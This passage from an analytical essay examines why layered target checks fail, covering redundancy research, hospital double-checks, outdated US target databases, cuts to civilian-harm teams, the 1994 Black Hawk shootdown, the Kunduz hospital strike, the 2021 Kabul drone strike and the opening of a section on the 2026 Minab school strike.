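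Pairs helped with the mammograms but not in the control room, and the number of tasks may be one reason. Cymek suggests that having several tasks at once may encourage loafing, and the mammogram inspectors had only one. A second person probably also had more to add with the mammograms, where a lone inspector missed most of the targets, than in the control room, where one diligent person could check nearly everything. Both mammogram inspectors also looked at the image itself. They would have done much worse if the second had received only a form on which the first had written "no target".

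Target review has features of both. Analysts with a batch of folders and a deadline are in something like the control-room situation. An earlier experiment that Cymek describes is even closer to target review, because participants checked a document that somebody else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the reviewer was less reliable. An earlier reviewer's good reputation can therefore weaken later checks.

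### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals use the same safeguard, requiring two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. There is surprisingly little evidence that this works.

Some studies did find a benefit from double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one person checking and 2.12 with two. The second checker reduced errors by more than a quarter, but this prevented less than one error per 1,000 medications, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses with double-checking. A survey of anaesthetists in Ethiopia, *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, mentions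 a randomised trial in the United States that also linked double checks to fewer errors.

By contrast, a systematic review summarised in the study of missed doses found not enough evidence to link double-checking with lower error rates. Most of the comparisons it covered either did not define an independent double check or did not record whether nurses made one, so they are weak evidence of what a proper check would achieve.

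Checks in practice can fall far short of the rule. In the simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, and performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose. Even when a second person does check, they may only confirm what the first has announced. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the research, calls this a "primed" check and warns that a completed form does not show that two people verified anything independently.

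*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made while ordering or preparing a drug and that a double check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, nurses had checked the incorrect step and passed it. Resuscitation leaves very little time, though, so it is closer to a short-notice strike than to a planned one.

American doctrine lets commanders choose whether to vet every target or only the risky ones. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, compared similar approaches to checking drugs. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. This is weak evidence for vetting every target, because units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that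 checked everything, which makes it hard to believe that selective checking caused the difference. Units with more errors may have introduced selective checks in response, or units with selective checks may report errors more honestly.

Together, the hospital studies make it unlikely that a second signature alone does much good. They provide less evidence about whether it helps to have a second person work out the dose from the original prescription without seeing the first answer.

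### Would another reviewer help?

Researchers who study accidents in organisations have argued about redundancy for decades, and they would disagree about whether a general should add a fifth reviewer.

The British psychologist James Reason famously compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes by people on the spot, and others from old decisions about budgets, design or training that may go unnoticed for years. On this view, a fifth reviewer adds another slice, which helps if its holes are somewhere else. A shared-source error is a hole in the same place in every slice, so there is no reason to expect another reader of the same database to help much. Reason also warned that many layers of defence can hide errors from the people who run the system.

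High-reliability researchers are more hopeful. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley began to study organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They thought redundancy was part of the reason, along with constant training and a culture in which people reported small problems and junior staff could stop an operation. They would expect a fifth reviewer to help if he had the power to stop a strike, which the intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target did not have.

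In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and in which one failure quickly leads to the next. Safety devices are parts too, so they can add to the complexity. A fifth reviewer means another handover, another version of the folder and another chance for two offices to misunderstand each other. Perrow's theory fits the last hours before a strike better than the months of preparation, when there is usually time to stop and ask questions, which is a reason to put extra checks early.

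*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applied the argument to guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan, a political scientist, warned that hiring more guards, the obvious response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less safe for three reasons. First, one failure can defeat all the backups at once, as in 1989, when debris from an exploding engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 airliner. Second, people may shirk because they expect others to do the work. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which he called overcompensation. A planner would be overcompensating if they proposed a doubtful target because "the lawyers will catch it".

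His model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective. Each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84 percent effective, but four are only 76 percent effective, five are 56 percent effective, and six are completely ineffective. Each guard in the group of four is 30 percent effective, which happens to match the inattentive reviewers in the table.

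Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse came from Sagan's choice of formula. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, their combined effectiveness reaches about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, combined effectiveness climbs to almost 100 percent and stays there as many more guards are added. Bunn noted that there was no public data on how strong the effect is. He also pointed out that extra guards can make each guard more effective, since guards who think they can win are less likely to run away.

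Bunn is right about the formula, since it's hard to believe that a sixth guard would make all the others useless. But his objection is much weaker against common failures, because no amount of individual effort helps if everyone depends on the same broken part. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common failures made the system backfire. Shirking mostly wasted effort, though it also made the common failures worse, and overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, but the simple probability model supports the same conclusion, since the number of reviewers hardly matters when s is large.

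Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organisational scholar, described "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book on the American fighters that shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. People adapt written rules to their daily work, usually for sensible local reasons, and nothing goes wrong for a long time. Meanwhile, each unit still assumes that the others follow the rules as written. Snook's account suggests that a fifth reviewer would do most good in his first months. He might begin by looking at new imagery for every target, later look at it only for targets that seemed odd, and eventually just read the folder. The other four would still believe that someone was looking at new imagery.

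## Target records, no-strike lists and civilian-harm teams

A reviewer who reads the target folder without looking at new imagery is relying on the database behind it. For American forces, that database has long been the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The DIA maintains it, and it holds standing information about other countries' forces, bases and infrastructure. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) explains that each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and that military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence under each number up to date.

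### Who has to update a record

*Defense Intelligence* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, groups the organisations involved with the database by role. Producers, which include defence intelligence agencies, the armed services' intelligence centres and the combatant commands, create and update the official records. Contributors, such as the NGA and the NSA, supply the raw material for these records, which consumers use to plan operations.

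The person who sees a change therefore often can't correct the record. If an imagery analyst at the NGA notices minibuses outside the eye clinic, someone in the office responsible for the entry still has to read the analyst's report, match it to the right site and edit the record. MIDB relies heavily on such manual updates.

Some observations never reach target records. MIDB connected to hundreds of other military systems in 2020, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, says that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database. An analyst's 2019 remark about changes at the Minab site stayed in an unconnected tool of this kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

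### How fast records go wrong

A record that was correct when written becomes less reliable over time because sites change use. If a share r of sites changes use each year and nobody reviews the records, the share that is wrong after t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. For illustration, a rate of 1 percent a year would leave about 68 of 1,000 records wrong after seven years, and a rate of 0.1 percent would leave about 7 wrong.

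| Years since the last review | Wrong records per 1,000, if 1% of sites change each year | Wrong records per 1,000, if 0.1% change each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 49 | 5 |
| 7 | 68 | 7 |
| 10 | 96 | 10 |
| 20 | 182 | 20 |

The bottom rows are plausible. According to The Decoder's summary, some American target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Not all of these errors would endanger civilians. If a barracks becomes an ammunition depot, the record is wrong but the site is still military. However, the error rate is probably highest for buildings that civilians can easily move into. A dry dock or a radar station is hard to use for anything else, but a walled compound with an ordinary two-storey building can become a clinic in a few months.

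A review helps only if the reviewer notices the change. At the 70 percent detection rate used in the earlier arithmetic, one careful review of the 1,000 seven-year-old records would cut the number of wrong ones from 68 to about 20.

Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development software had built-in alerts for intelligence that needed rechecking, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside before the war with Iran. People can easily get used to dismissing alerts when most of the flagged records are correct. If an alert depends only on age, it will appear on all 1,000 of the seven-year-old records, even though about 932 are still correct if 1 percent change each year. Someone who checked a dozen of them would have about a 43 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The alerts correctly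 indicate a risk, but they don't show which 68 or so records are out of date.

### Why upkeep loses

Tenet, who ran the CIA when the Belgrade embassy was bombed, told Congress that he blamed the bad data more on how managers used their resources than on a shortage of money. He said they had for too long moved people and attention to current operations and away from basic database work, which he called "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated".

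Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, has since made much the same complaint. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Much counterterrorism work involves tracking individuals, which does little to keep records of another country's bases current.

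When a war approaches, all the records need checking at once. The Independent reports that officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack on Iran. Analysts reportedly updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first, and had not reached all the fixed ones when the strikes began. This order makes sense on any given day, since a missile launcher can move miles within an hour. At a 1 percent annual rate of change, leaving a fixed site for another week adds only about a 0.02 percent chance that its record is wrong. But the same reasoning applies every week, so a fixed site can go unchecked for years without anyone making an obviously bad decision.

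### The delayed replacement

In 2018, the DIA began developing the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB. According to the GAO, MARS was meant to take in much more data and automate much of the work that people do by hand in MIDB. It would also include publicly available information, which MIDB lacks. That information could be very useful for identifying schools and clinics, which usually have no reason to hide.

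The DIA planned only limited software fixes for MIDB, so each delay to MARS kept users on a database that the GAO had already found unable to meet current needs. The GAO also criticised the DIA for having no comprehensive plan to involve the people who would use MARS. Pandemic restrictions kept the auditors from analysing the classified cost and schedule figures, so their report is little help in judging the delay.

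In 2023 the DIA's director expected MARS to be fully operational in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov (2023). A year later, officials expected it to be about a year late, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gives the revised date as early 2026, with MIDB to be retired afterwards. The war with Iran began that February, and the older intelligence behind the war's target lists came from MIDB and MARS, according to SAN, an American news site that relays CNN's reporting. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

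Finishing MARS would not by itself correct old mistakes. The director described it as taking "everything that's in MIDB" and adding modern tools. If that includes the errors, a clinic recorded as a depot will still be listed as a depot in MARS until a person or software checks the entry against other evidence.

### The sites that nobody lists

No-strike lists also go out of date, and they are less complete to begin with. Analysts put military targets first because those could endanger American forces. Tenet said the databases neglected embassies, except for American ones, which the United States might have to evacuate. Analysts may learn that an enemy battery is missing from the database when it fires, but a clinic does nothing that would alert them to its omission.

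Gaps in the two kinds of list also have different consequences. If a target list omits a depot, the force misses a chance to bomb it, but if a no-strike list omits a clinic, the check finds nothing, just as it would if the clinic didn't exist. A no-strike list therefore has to be nearly complete to be reassuring. Tenet thought it was impossible to keep databases current for cities around the world, and he was surely right, at least for people working by hand.

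When a military site becomes civilian, somebody should correct its target record and add it to the no-strike list. Either update would expose the error, but both depend on someone noticing the change and passing it on. If nobody does, the target record will still describe the site as military and the no-strike list will omit it, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

### What the collateral damage estimate leaves out

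The collateral damage estimate relies on the record for the target's identity, as in the eye clinic case, so the step that seems most likely to save a school may fail to do so if the record is wrong.

Suppose a record lists a building as a barracks, but it is now a school with 150 pupils inside. The analyst enters the aimpoint, the weapon and the surrounding buildings, and finds that the strike would probably kill one person in a nearby house. The result leaves out the pupils because the analyst has no reason to think there are civilians in a barracks. If planners then choose a smaller bomb to protect the house, the estimate of civilian deaths falls almost to zero, but the pupils are in as much danger as before.

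The missing number can be large even when a mistake is unlikely. If there is a 0.7 percent chance that the barracks has become a school, and the strike would kill everyone inside, expected civilian deaths rise by about one, which doubles the original estimate. If the chance is 6.8 percent, they rise by about ten.

A low estimate of civilian casualties can also reduce later scrutiny. If a school is recorded as a barracks, the estimate may stay below the limit at which a target goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

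### Starting from the civilians

Civilian-harm teams look at the same building and ask who lives, works or studies there. In *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026), a broadcast by the American network NPR, Bowman describes specialists watching people go in and out of a building to work out whether it is a military headquarters or a school.

The Pentagon built these teams up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. A year later it released its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which had 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by September 2025, according to the Pentagon's internal watchdog (DoD Inspector General, 2026). One objective was to improve knowledge of the civilian environment in targeting. Another was to reduce target misidentification and the cognitive biases behind it, such as seeing what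 one expects to see. The plan relied partly on red teams to do this, which look for other explanations and challenge the main one.

Some of this was used in real operations. The Department of War (a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025) describes in its *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) how US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, brought red-team and civilian-environment analysts into targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The centre's basic course spent a day on outside sources of data, with help from aid groups and the Red Cross. That day may have been the most useful part, because a civilian-harm team can make an independent check by asking an aid group where schools are, but not by taking its map from the same old databases that other reviewers use.

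Two laws support the programme. The defence authorisation act for 2019 requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The Pentagon wrote instruction DoDI 3000.17 in December 2023 to meet this requirement. The act for 2023 requires the Pentagon to run the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands.

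The programme was unfinished when the cuts came. CIVIC (2024), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, found that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts by October 2024. The DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon had mostly or partly completed every objective by February 2025, but that the steering committee had not settled which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. The inspectors also reported that users who tested the planned database of civilian harm found it unusable, and that the Joint Staff had not defined how certain the intelligence must be for a positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terms.

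It is also hard to say how many errors the teams prevented. In 2024 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effect, but the Pentagon did not agree. The best evidence that the teams worked is therefore the opinion of commanders who had used them.

### The cuts

Soon after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025, he asked senior commanders about cutting the programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program* reports that he gave them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three. CENTCOM pressed to keep its full staff of 16 and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification".

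The cuts went deeper than most of the commanders had wanted, though sources count them differently. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff across a number of teams fell by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Fadel and Bowman report a fall from more than 150 people to about two dozen, or about 84 percent. By the Department of War's count, the centre shrank from about 40 people to 9 during 2025. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team went from 10 people to one. AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, confirmed this to senators but said the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties.

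Pentagon and Army officials proposed shrinking or closing the centre in February 2025, and in May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. The DoD Inspector General found that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the steering committee had stopped meeting, the Army had stopped paying for the civilian-harm database and its red-team instructors, and many staff had left or moved to other work. One command official did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change completely.

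The effects went beyond target review. The Intercept (2026) reports that Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, tried to send Southern Command its evidence from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026 and learned that the command had no way of handling such reports. Outside reports like these are one of the few ways a military can find out that it has misidentified a target.

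### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth has argued that restrictive rules and the lawyers behind them keep soldiers from fighting effectively, and that a focus on protecting civilians is at odds with "maximum lethality". His argument concerns how much risk to civilians a commander should accept. It is a much weaker objection to checking whether a building is still a barracks, because a missile that hits a school by mistake does no damage to the enemy. Joint Staff and command officials similarly warned the inspectors that misidentification wastes munitions.

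Other officials deny that the Pentagon scrapped the programme. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that restructuring caused some of the disruption, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspectors that the Pentagon was obeying both laws because it had named the required official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance and said that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspectors replied that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy, and that the law gives the centre specific tasks. They did not find a violation, writing only that the Pentagon "may not comply", but they have the better argument, because a centre with nine staff can stay open and still be unable to carry out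 those tasks.

Another argument is that software can do the job better. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports a defence official's claim that Maven offers a "better layer of protection". The centre's own work gives this some support. It built a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant that, in one exercise, cut the time staff needed to validate civilian information by 97 percent. But that figure, which comes from the Pentagon's own report, measures speed and does not show how often the answers were right. The centre's specialists also designed the tool, so its performance is a poor reason to dismiss most of them.

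CENTCOM refilled a handful of the lost posts during the Iran campaign, according to SAN. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon considered restoring more. *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, an Atlantic article reposted by RecentlyHeard, reports that as many as half of the lost posts could return. Fadel and Bowman give a planned total of about 70 people, less than half the original number. Hegseth had not signed the proposal by the end of August.

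More staff on civilian-harm teams would help only if commanders let them review targets. Officials involved in the Minab investigation told the Los Angeles Times that no civilian-harm team had reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

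## Misidentification in short-notice strikes

Wrong targets can also come from short-notice strikes, where people sometimes identify the target live, from a cockpit, a camera feed or a description over the radio, rather than from a years-old database entry. They can still assume that somebody else has checked it. This happened over Iraq in 1994, in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015 and in Kabul in 2021.

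### The Black Hawks over Iraq

In the early 1990s the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying allied officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser through this zone. The pilots of two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, a Russian-made helicopter, and shot both down. All 26 people aboard died. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation, describes several checks that could have prevented this.

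The pilots should have learned from the daily flight order that the helicopters were there, but it listed flying times for other aircraft and only "as required" for the Black Hawks. Fighters were also supposed to search the zone before anyone else entered, so the pilots had little reason to expect friendly aircraft.

The fighter pilots also ran an electronic check, in which a fighter sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. In one mode, the Black Hawks were using the code for flights outside the zone, as other Black Hawk crews routinely did. In a more secure mode, the lead fighter pilot received a friendly answer for about a second, then nothing. Air Force analysts later found that some of his attempts should have produced an answer whatever code the helicopters used, and nobody has established why he didn't see one. A missing answer is poor evidence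 that an aircraft is hostile, because equipment and codes can fail.

The pilots were also supported by a radar aircraft, whose crew were responsible for identifying unknown aircraft and warning the fighters. The pilots told this crew twice about unknown contacts. According to The Virginian-Pilot, the crew replied "clean there", meaning their radar showed nothing at that location. But signals identifying the helicopters as friendly began to appear on the crew's screens about seven minutes before the shootdown, and for two minutes they were continuous. Nobody told the pilots, so the last they heard about the contacts was already out of date.

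The crew knew that the helicopters had flown into the zone. Major General James Andrus, who led the Air Force's accident board, tried to explain why they said nothing in an opinion reproduced in GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*. He wrote that the controllers did not clearly understand who was responsible for supporting the helicopters and did not see them as an integral part of the air operation. Four officers had access to the friendly signals, but he found no evidence that any of the four had recognised or acted on them. One controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone and another handled those inside it, so each could easily have thought the other was responsible for the helicopters.

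The last check was a visual identification. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots, 1,000 feet to the side of the helicopters and 500 feet above them, according to Stars and Stripes (1994). He saw them for three or four seconds and radioed "Tally two Hinds". His wingman passed farther away, saw them for two or three seconds, and couldn't tell what type they were. When asked to confirm the identification, the wingman radioed "Tally two".

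The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The accident board thought the lead pilot could reasonably have understood that his wingman had independently seen two Hinds. But the lead pilot may not have been waiting for confirmation at all. The wingman said on three occasions that the lead had overridden his own request for it, and an investigating officer thought the lead had begun to play down how much he had needed it. Either way, the wingman never made the second identification and did not say so. His lack of objection may have been more reassuring because he was also a squadron commander and an instructor.

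The lead pilot told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks looked like the Hind's wing-mounted weapons. A pilot who expected Black Hawks might have recognised the tanks. Neither of the two pilots had received adequate recent training in telling aircraft apart.

An officer aboard the radar aircraft represented the air commander and also had the authority to call off the attack. The rules required pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. The F-15 pilots did not do so, but he heard them talking to the controller. He testified that he did not intervene because he did not think they had committed to an attack yet, and that he was working on a plan in case the Iraqis had set a trap. The accident board treated the missing report as unimportant, partly because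 the pilots had reason to believe that he was listening. If they did believe this, they could have taken his silence as permission to attack, while he took the lack of a report as a sign that there was still time to stop them.

This check had worked a week earlier. Another officer in the same post heard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft, which he had worked out was outside the zone. He ordered them to stop, and they ignored him at first but eventually obeyed. Afterwards the director of operations reminded the fighter pilots' representative that this officer's decisions were final.

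### The hospital in Kunduz

CENTCOM had correctly listed the trauma hospital in Kunduz, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), as a protected site since October 2014. When fighting reached the city in September 2015, MSF also sent the hospital's coordinates to several American and Afghan headquarters.

In the early hours of 3 October, an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 rounds at the hospital over half an hour, after its crew had watched the building for 68 minutes. The US Army's inquiry, *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (Hickman, 2016), counted at least 30 dead. The charity, Doctors Without Borders (2016), puts the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, accepted the inquiry's answers to the specific questions he had set but rejected most of its general findings as unrelated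 to the direct cause of the strike.

The crew never had the no-strike list. They took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft already supporting American troops in the city had run out of ammunition. They had no mission briefing or charts of protected sites, and the gunship's systems held no such data for Kunduz. An officer emailed them the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed before the message arrived. His operations centre did not check that the crew had received it and did not try to pass it by radio.

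Afghan special forces planned to clear a different site that night, a compound belonging to Afghanistan's intelligence service. A ground controller, the soldier who directs aircraft for troops, gave the gunship its coordinates. The crew had moved to avoid a threat from the ground. Their sensors were less accurate from the new position, and the coordinates led their camera to an open field. The camera operator searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. Another crew member entered it in the fire-control system "since that's most likely what it is".

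The navigator asked the ground controller to confirm that the large compound southwest of the coordinates was the target. The controller said yes about fifteen seconds later. But the navigator had not read out the compound's own coordinates, so nobody outside the aircraft could tell which building he meant.

| Who | What they had before the strike | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan special forces | A description of the intended target | Any view of the building on the crew's screen |
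| Ground commander and controller | The correct coordinates, and the Afghans' description | A view of the intended target |
| Gunship crew | A live picture of the hospital | The no-strike list |
| Headquarters | The hospital's coordinates | The coordinates of the building the crew was watching |

The crew came close to finding the mistake. When the gunship returned to a position over the city, the camera operator entered the original coordinates again, and this time they led to the intelligence compound. He told the others that he wanted to be completely sure before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", which means only that he had heard. The navigator then told the ground controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which was the result of the earlier, less accurate attempt. The crew never reported the new result to anyone outside the aircraft.

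From then on, the crew relied on a verbal description that the ground commander had received through an interpreter. The compound was supposed to have an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. Hickman noted that this description fit a typical Afghan urban area. If the crew had been 70 percent sure they had the right compound, and nine out of ten wrong compounds would also have fit the description, the match should have raised their confidence only to about 72 percent.

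The crew also asked which side the gate was on, which was a better question because this was the one detail that distinguished the two sites. The controller said north. The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, while the intelligence compound, the intended target, had a vehicle gate only on the south. The answer therefore matched the wrong site. A crew member later wrote that after this they had known "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the target.

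In their last question about the building, the crew asked the controller to confirm that it was the "T-shaped building", which gave him the answer. He confirmed it, although he could not see the building. Agreeing was easier than working out the answer independently, as it is for the nurses who confirm a dose that a colleague has just read out. If the crew had asked what shape the building was, his answer might have revealed a mismatch.

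A description of one building was again applied to the other. When the crew reported nine men in the compound, the controller immediately replied that the Taliban held it and that the men were therefore hostile. He was talking about the intelligence compound, but the crew was watching the hospital. They had seen no hostile act there, and one of them could not tell whether the men were carrying anything.

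The ground commander heard gunfire, believed that the Afghan convoy was pinned down close to its target, and ordered the attack to protect it. The gunship's sensors had found the convoy still at the airfield, about nine kilometres from the target by road, and it was not under fire.

Less than a minute before firing, a crew member radioed in the target's coordinates, which gave the special operations headquarters one last chance to compare them with its own list. But he used the wrong procedure, and nobody acknowledged the message. The headquarters thought the Afghans' objective was a prison in the south of the city and had a drone watching that instead.

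By 02:19, eleven minutes after the first shot, an MSF representative had phoned this headquarters to say that the hospital was under attack. Staff asked the gunship for its target coordinates and received them. Two minutes later they asked the crew to verify that there had been no effects on the trauma centre "to the south". The crew replied that all their fire was in and around the T-shaped building. Headquarters still assumed that the hospital was near the target, so it asked about collateral damage instead of asking what the target was.

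An officer then telephoned MSF again to check the location. At 02:33 he reported back, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." The headquarters contacted the ground commander but never ordered the gunship to cease fire itself. The commander's controller told the crew to stop at about 02:38, a minute after their last round.

Campbell's recommendations included backup communications in case a system failed and written instructions for using the no-strike list. He also wanted to remove unnecessary duplication among command systems so that headquarters would share one picture of events. A shared picture might have helped in Kunduz, where the right information was spread across several systems, but any mistake in it would reach every headquarters at once.

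### The white car in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack. Three days later they followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile from a drone. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children.

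Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and announced his findings that November. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit existing beliefs.

The suspicion began with intelligence about a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Analysts then saw such a car stop at a house they linked to the Islamic State. After that, the driver's ordinary errands looked to them like preparations for a bombing. When he handled a computer bag, the analysts thought it might hold explosives. He and his colleagues also loaded heavy containers, which the New York Times later found, using security-camera footage, held water. After the strike, officials first described a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried explosives, and later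 said a propane tank was the more likely cause.

Eight hours of watching can make people more certain without telling them much. Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts start with odds of 1 to 20 that the driver is a bomber, then see him do six things they consider twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. Their odds double six times, to about 3 to 1, or a 76 percent chance. But if an aid worker on his rounds would do the same six things just as often as a bomber, the odds should still be 1 to 20.

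The main check was made by the strike cell, the team running the operation, which judged that the car was a threat and that no civilians were close enough to be hurt. Analysts elsewhere supported the cell, and its members could reasonably expect anyone who saw a problem to speak up. But Said found that information had not passed properly between the people involved. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before launch, which Said thought was easy to miss in real time unless someone was looking for it. His full report is classified, and the public summary does not include what people in the cell said to one another, so it is hard to tell whether anyone voiced a doubt.

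Said recommended that strike cells have procedures against confirmation bias, such as a red team, and share information better with the people supporting them during an operation. Said also recommended that the military review how it checks for civilians before a strike. The 2022 civilian-harm programme later took up some of the same ideas.

A red team in Kabul would have watched the same video, so it would not have been a fully independent check. It could still have helped by asking what the driver's day would look like if he worked for a charity. That question might have led someone to find out who used the buildings he visited, which would have been new evidence.

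### What time pressure adds

Most of these failures also occur in planned strikes. People treated a tentative judgement as certain once it had been passed to them, as happened with the guess about the Belgrade building. "Tally two" was taken to mean two Hinds, and what was "most likely" the target was treated as the target. In Iraq and Kunduz, somebody in the chain also had information that could have stopped the attack, but did not realise that the people who needed it lacked it, and those people did not know to ask.

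Live identification adds the risk that silence will be mistaken for approval. Vetting staff record when a vote is missing, but nobody records when a radio call goes unanswered. The officer on the radar aircraft said nothing because he was still thinking, and the pilots could not tell his silence from approval. An acknowledgement such as "Copy" can be just as misleading, because it sounds like agreement even when the listener has not taken in the point.

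Information also goes out of date much faster in short-notice strikes. "Clean there" was out of date within minutes. In Kunduz, the navigator passed on the first, inaccurate reading of the coordinates after the camera operator had already obtained a better one. When information changes, someone has to notice and withdraw the old version, over a radio that may be breaking up, while everyone is busy with other tasks.

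People watching a live target, unlike an analyst with an old photograph, can look again from another angle. A pilot can do this by making another pass. The F-15 wingman said afterwards, "We should have taken another pass".

He and his leader did not need to hurry. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them inside the zone. The task force commander suspected that the pilots hurried partly because of a rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The crews in Kunduz and Kabul had more reason to hurry. The troops in Kunduz had been fighting for almost four days with little rest, and the team in Kabul feared another bombing. But the Kunduz crew had 68 minutes, and the Kabul crew had eight hours. More time would not have helped much if they had spent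 it watching the same building or car and still believing the same thing about it.

The changes commanders made after the Iraq shootdown are encouraging because most would have taken a pilot only a few seconds. Commanders put helicopter flight times on the daily order and required every aircraft to pass a check of its secure identification signal before entering the zone. They gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades so that a pilot above could see whose helicopter it was.

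## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children were inside. The school was easy to recognise from above because it had blue and pink walls and a sports field marked out on the asphalt.

Anyone can check the satellite images that show how the site changed. Amnesty International and a UN fact-finding mission have published findings on the attack. But nearly everything known about the American target record, and about who did or didn't check it, comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its own inquiry.

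### Ten years of visible changes

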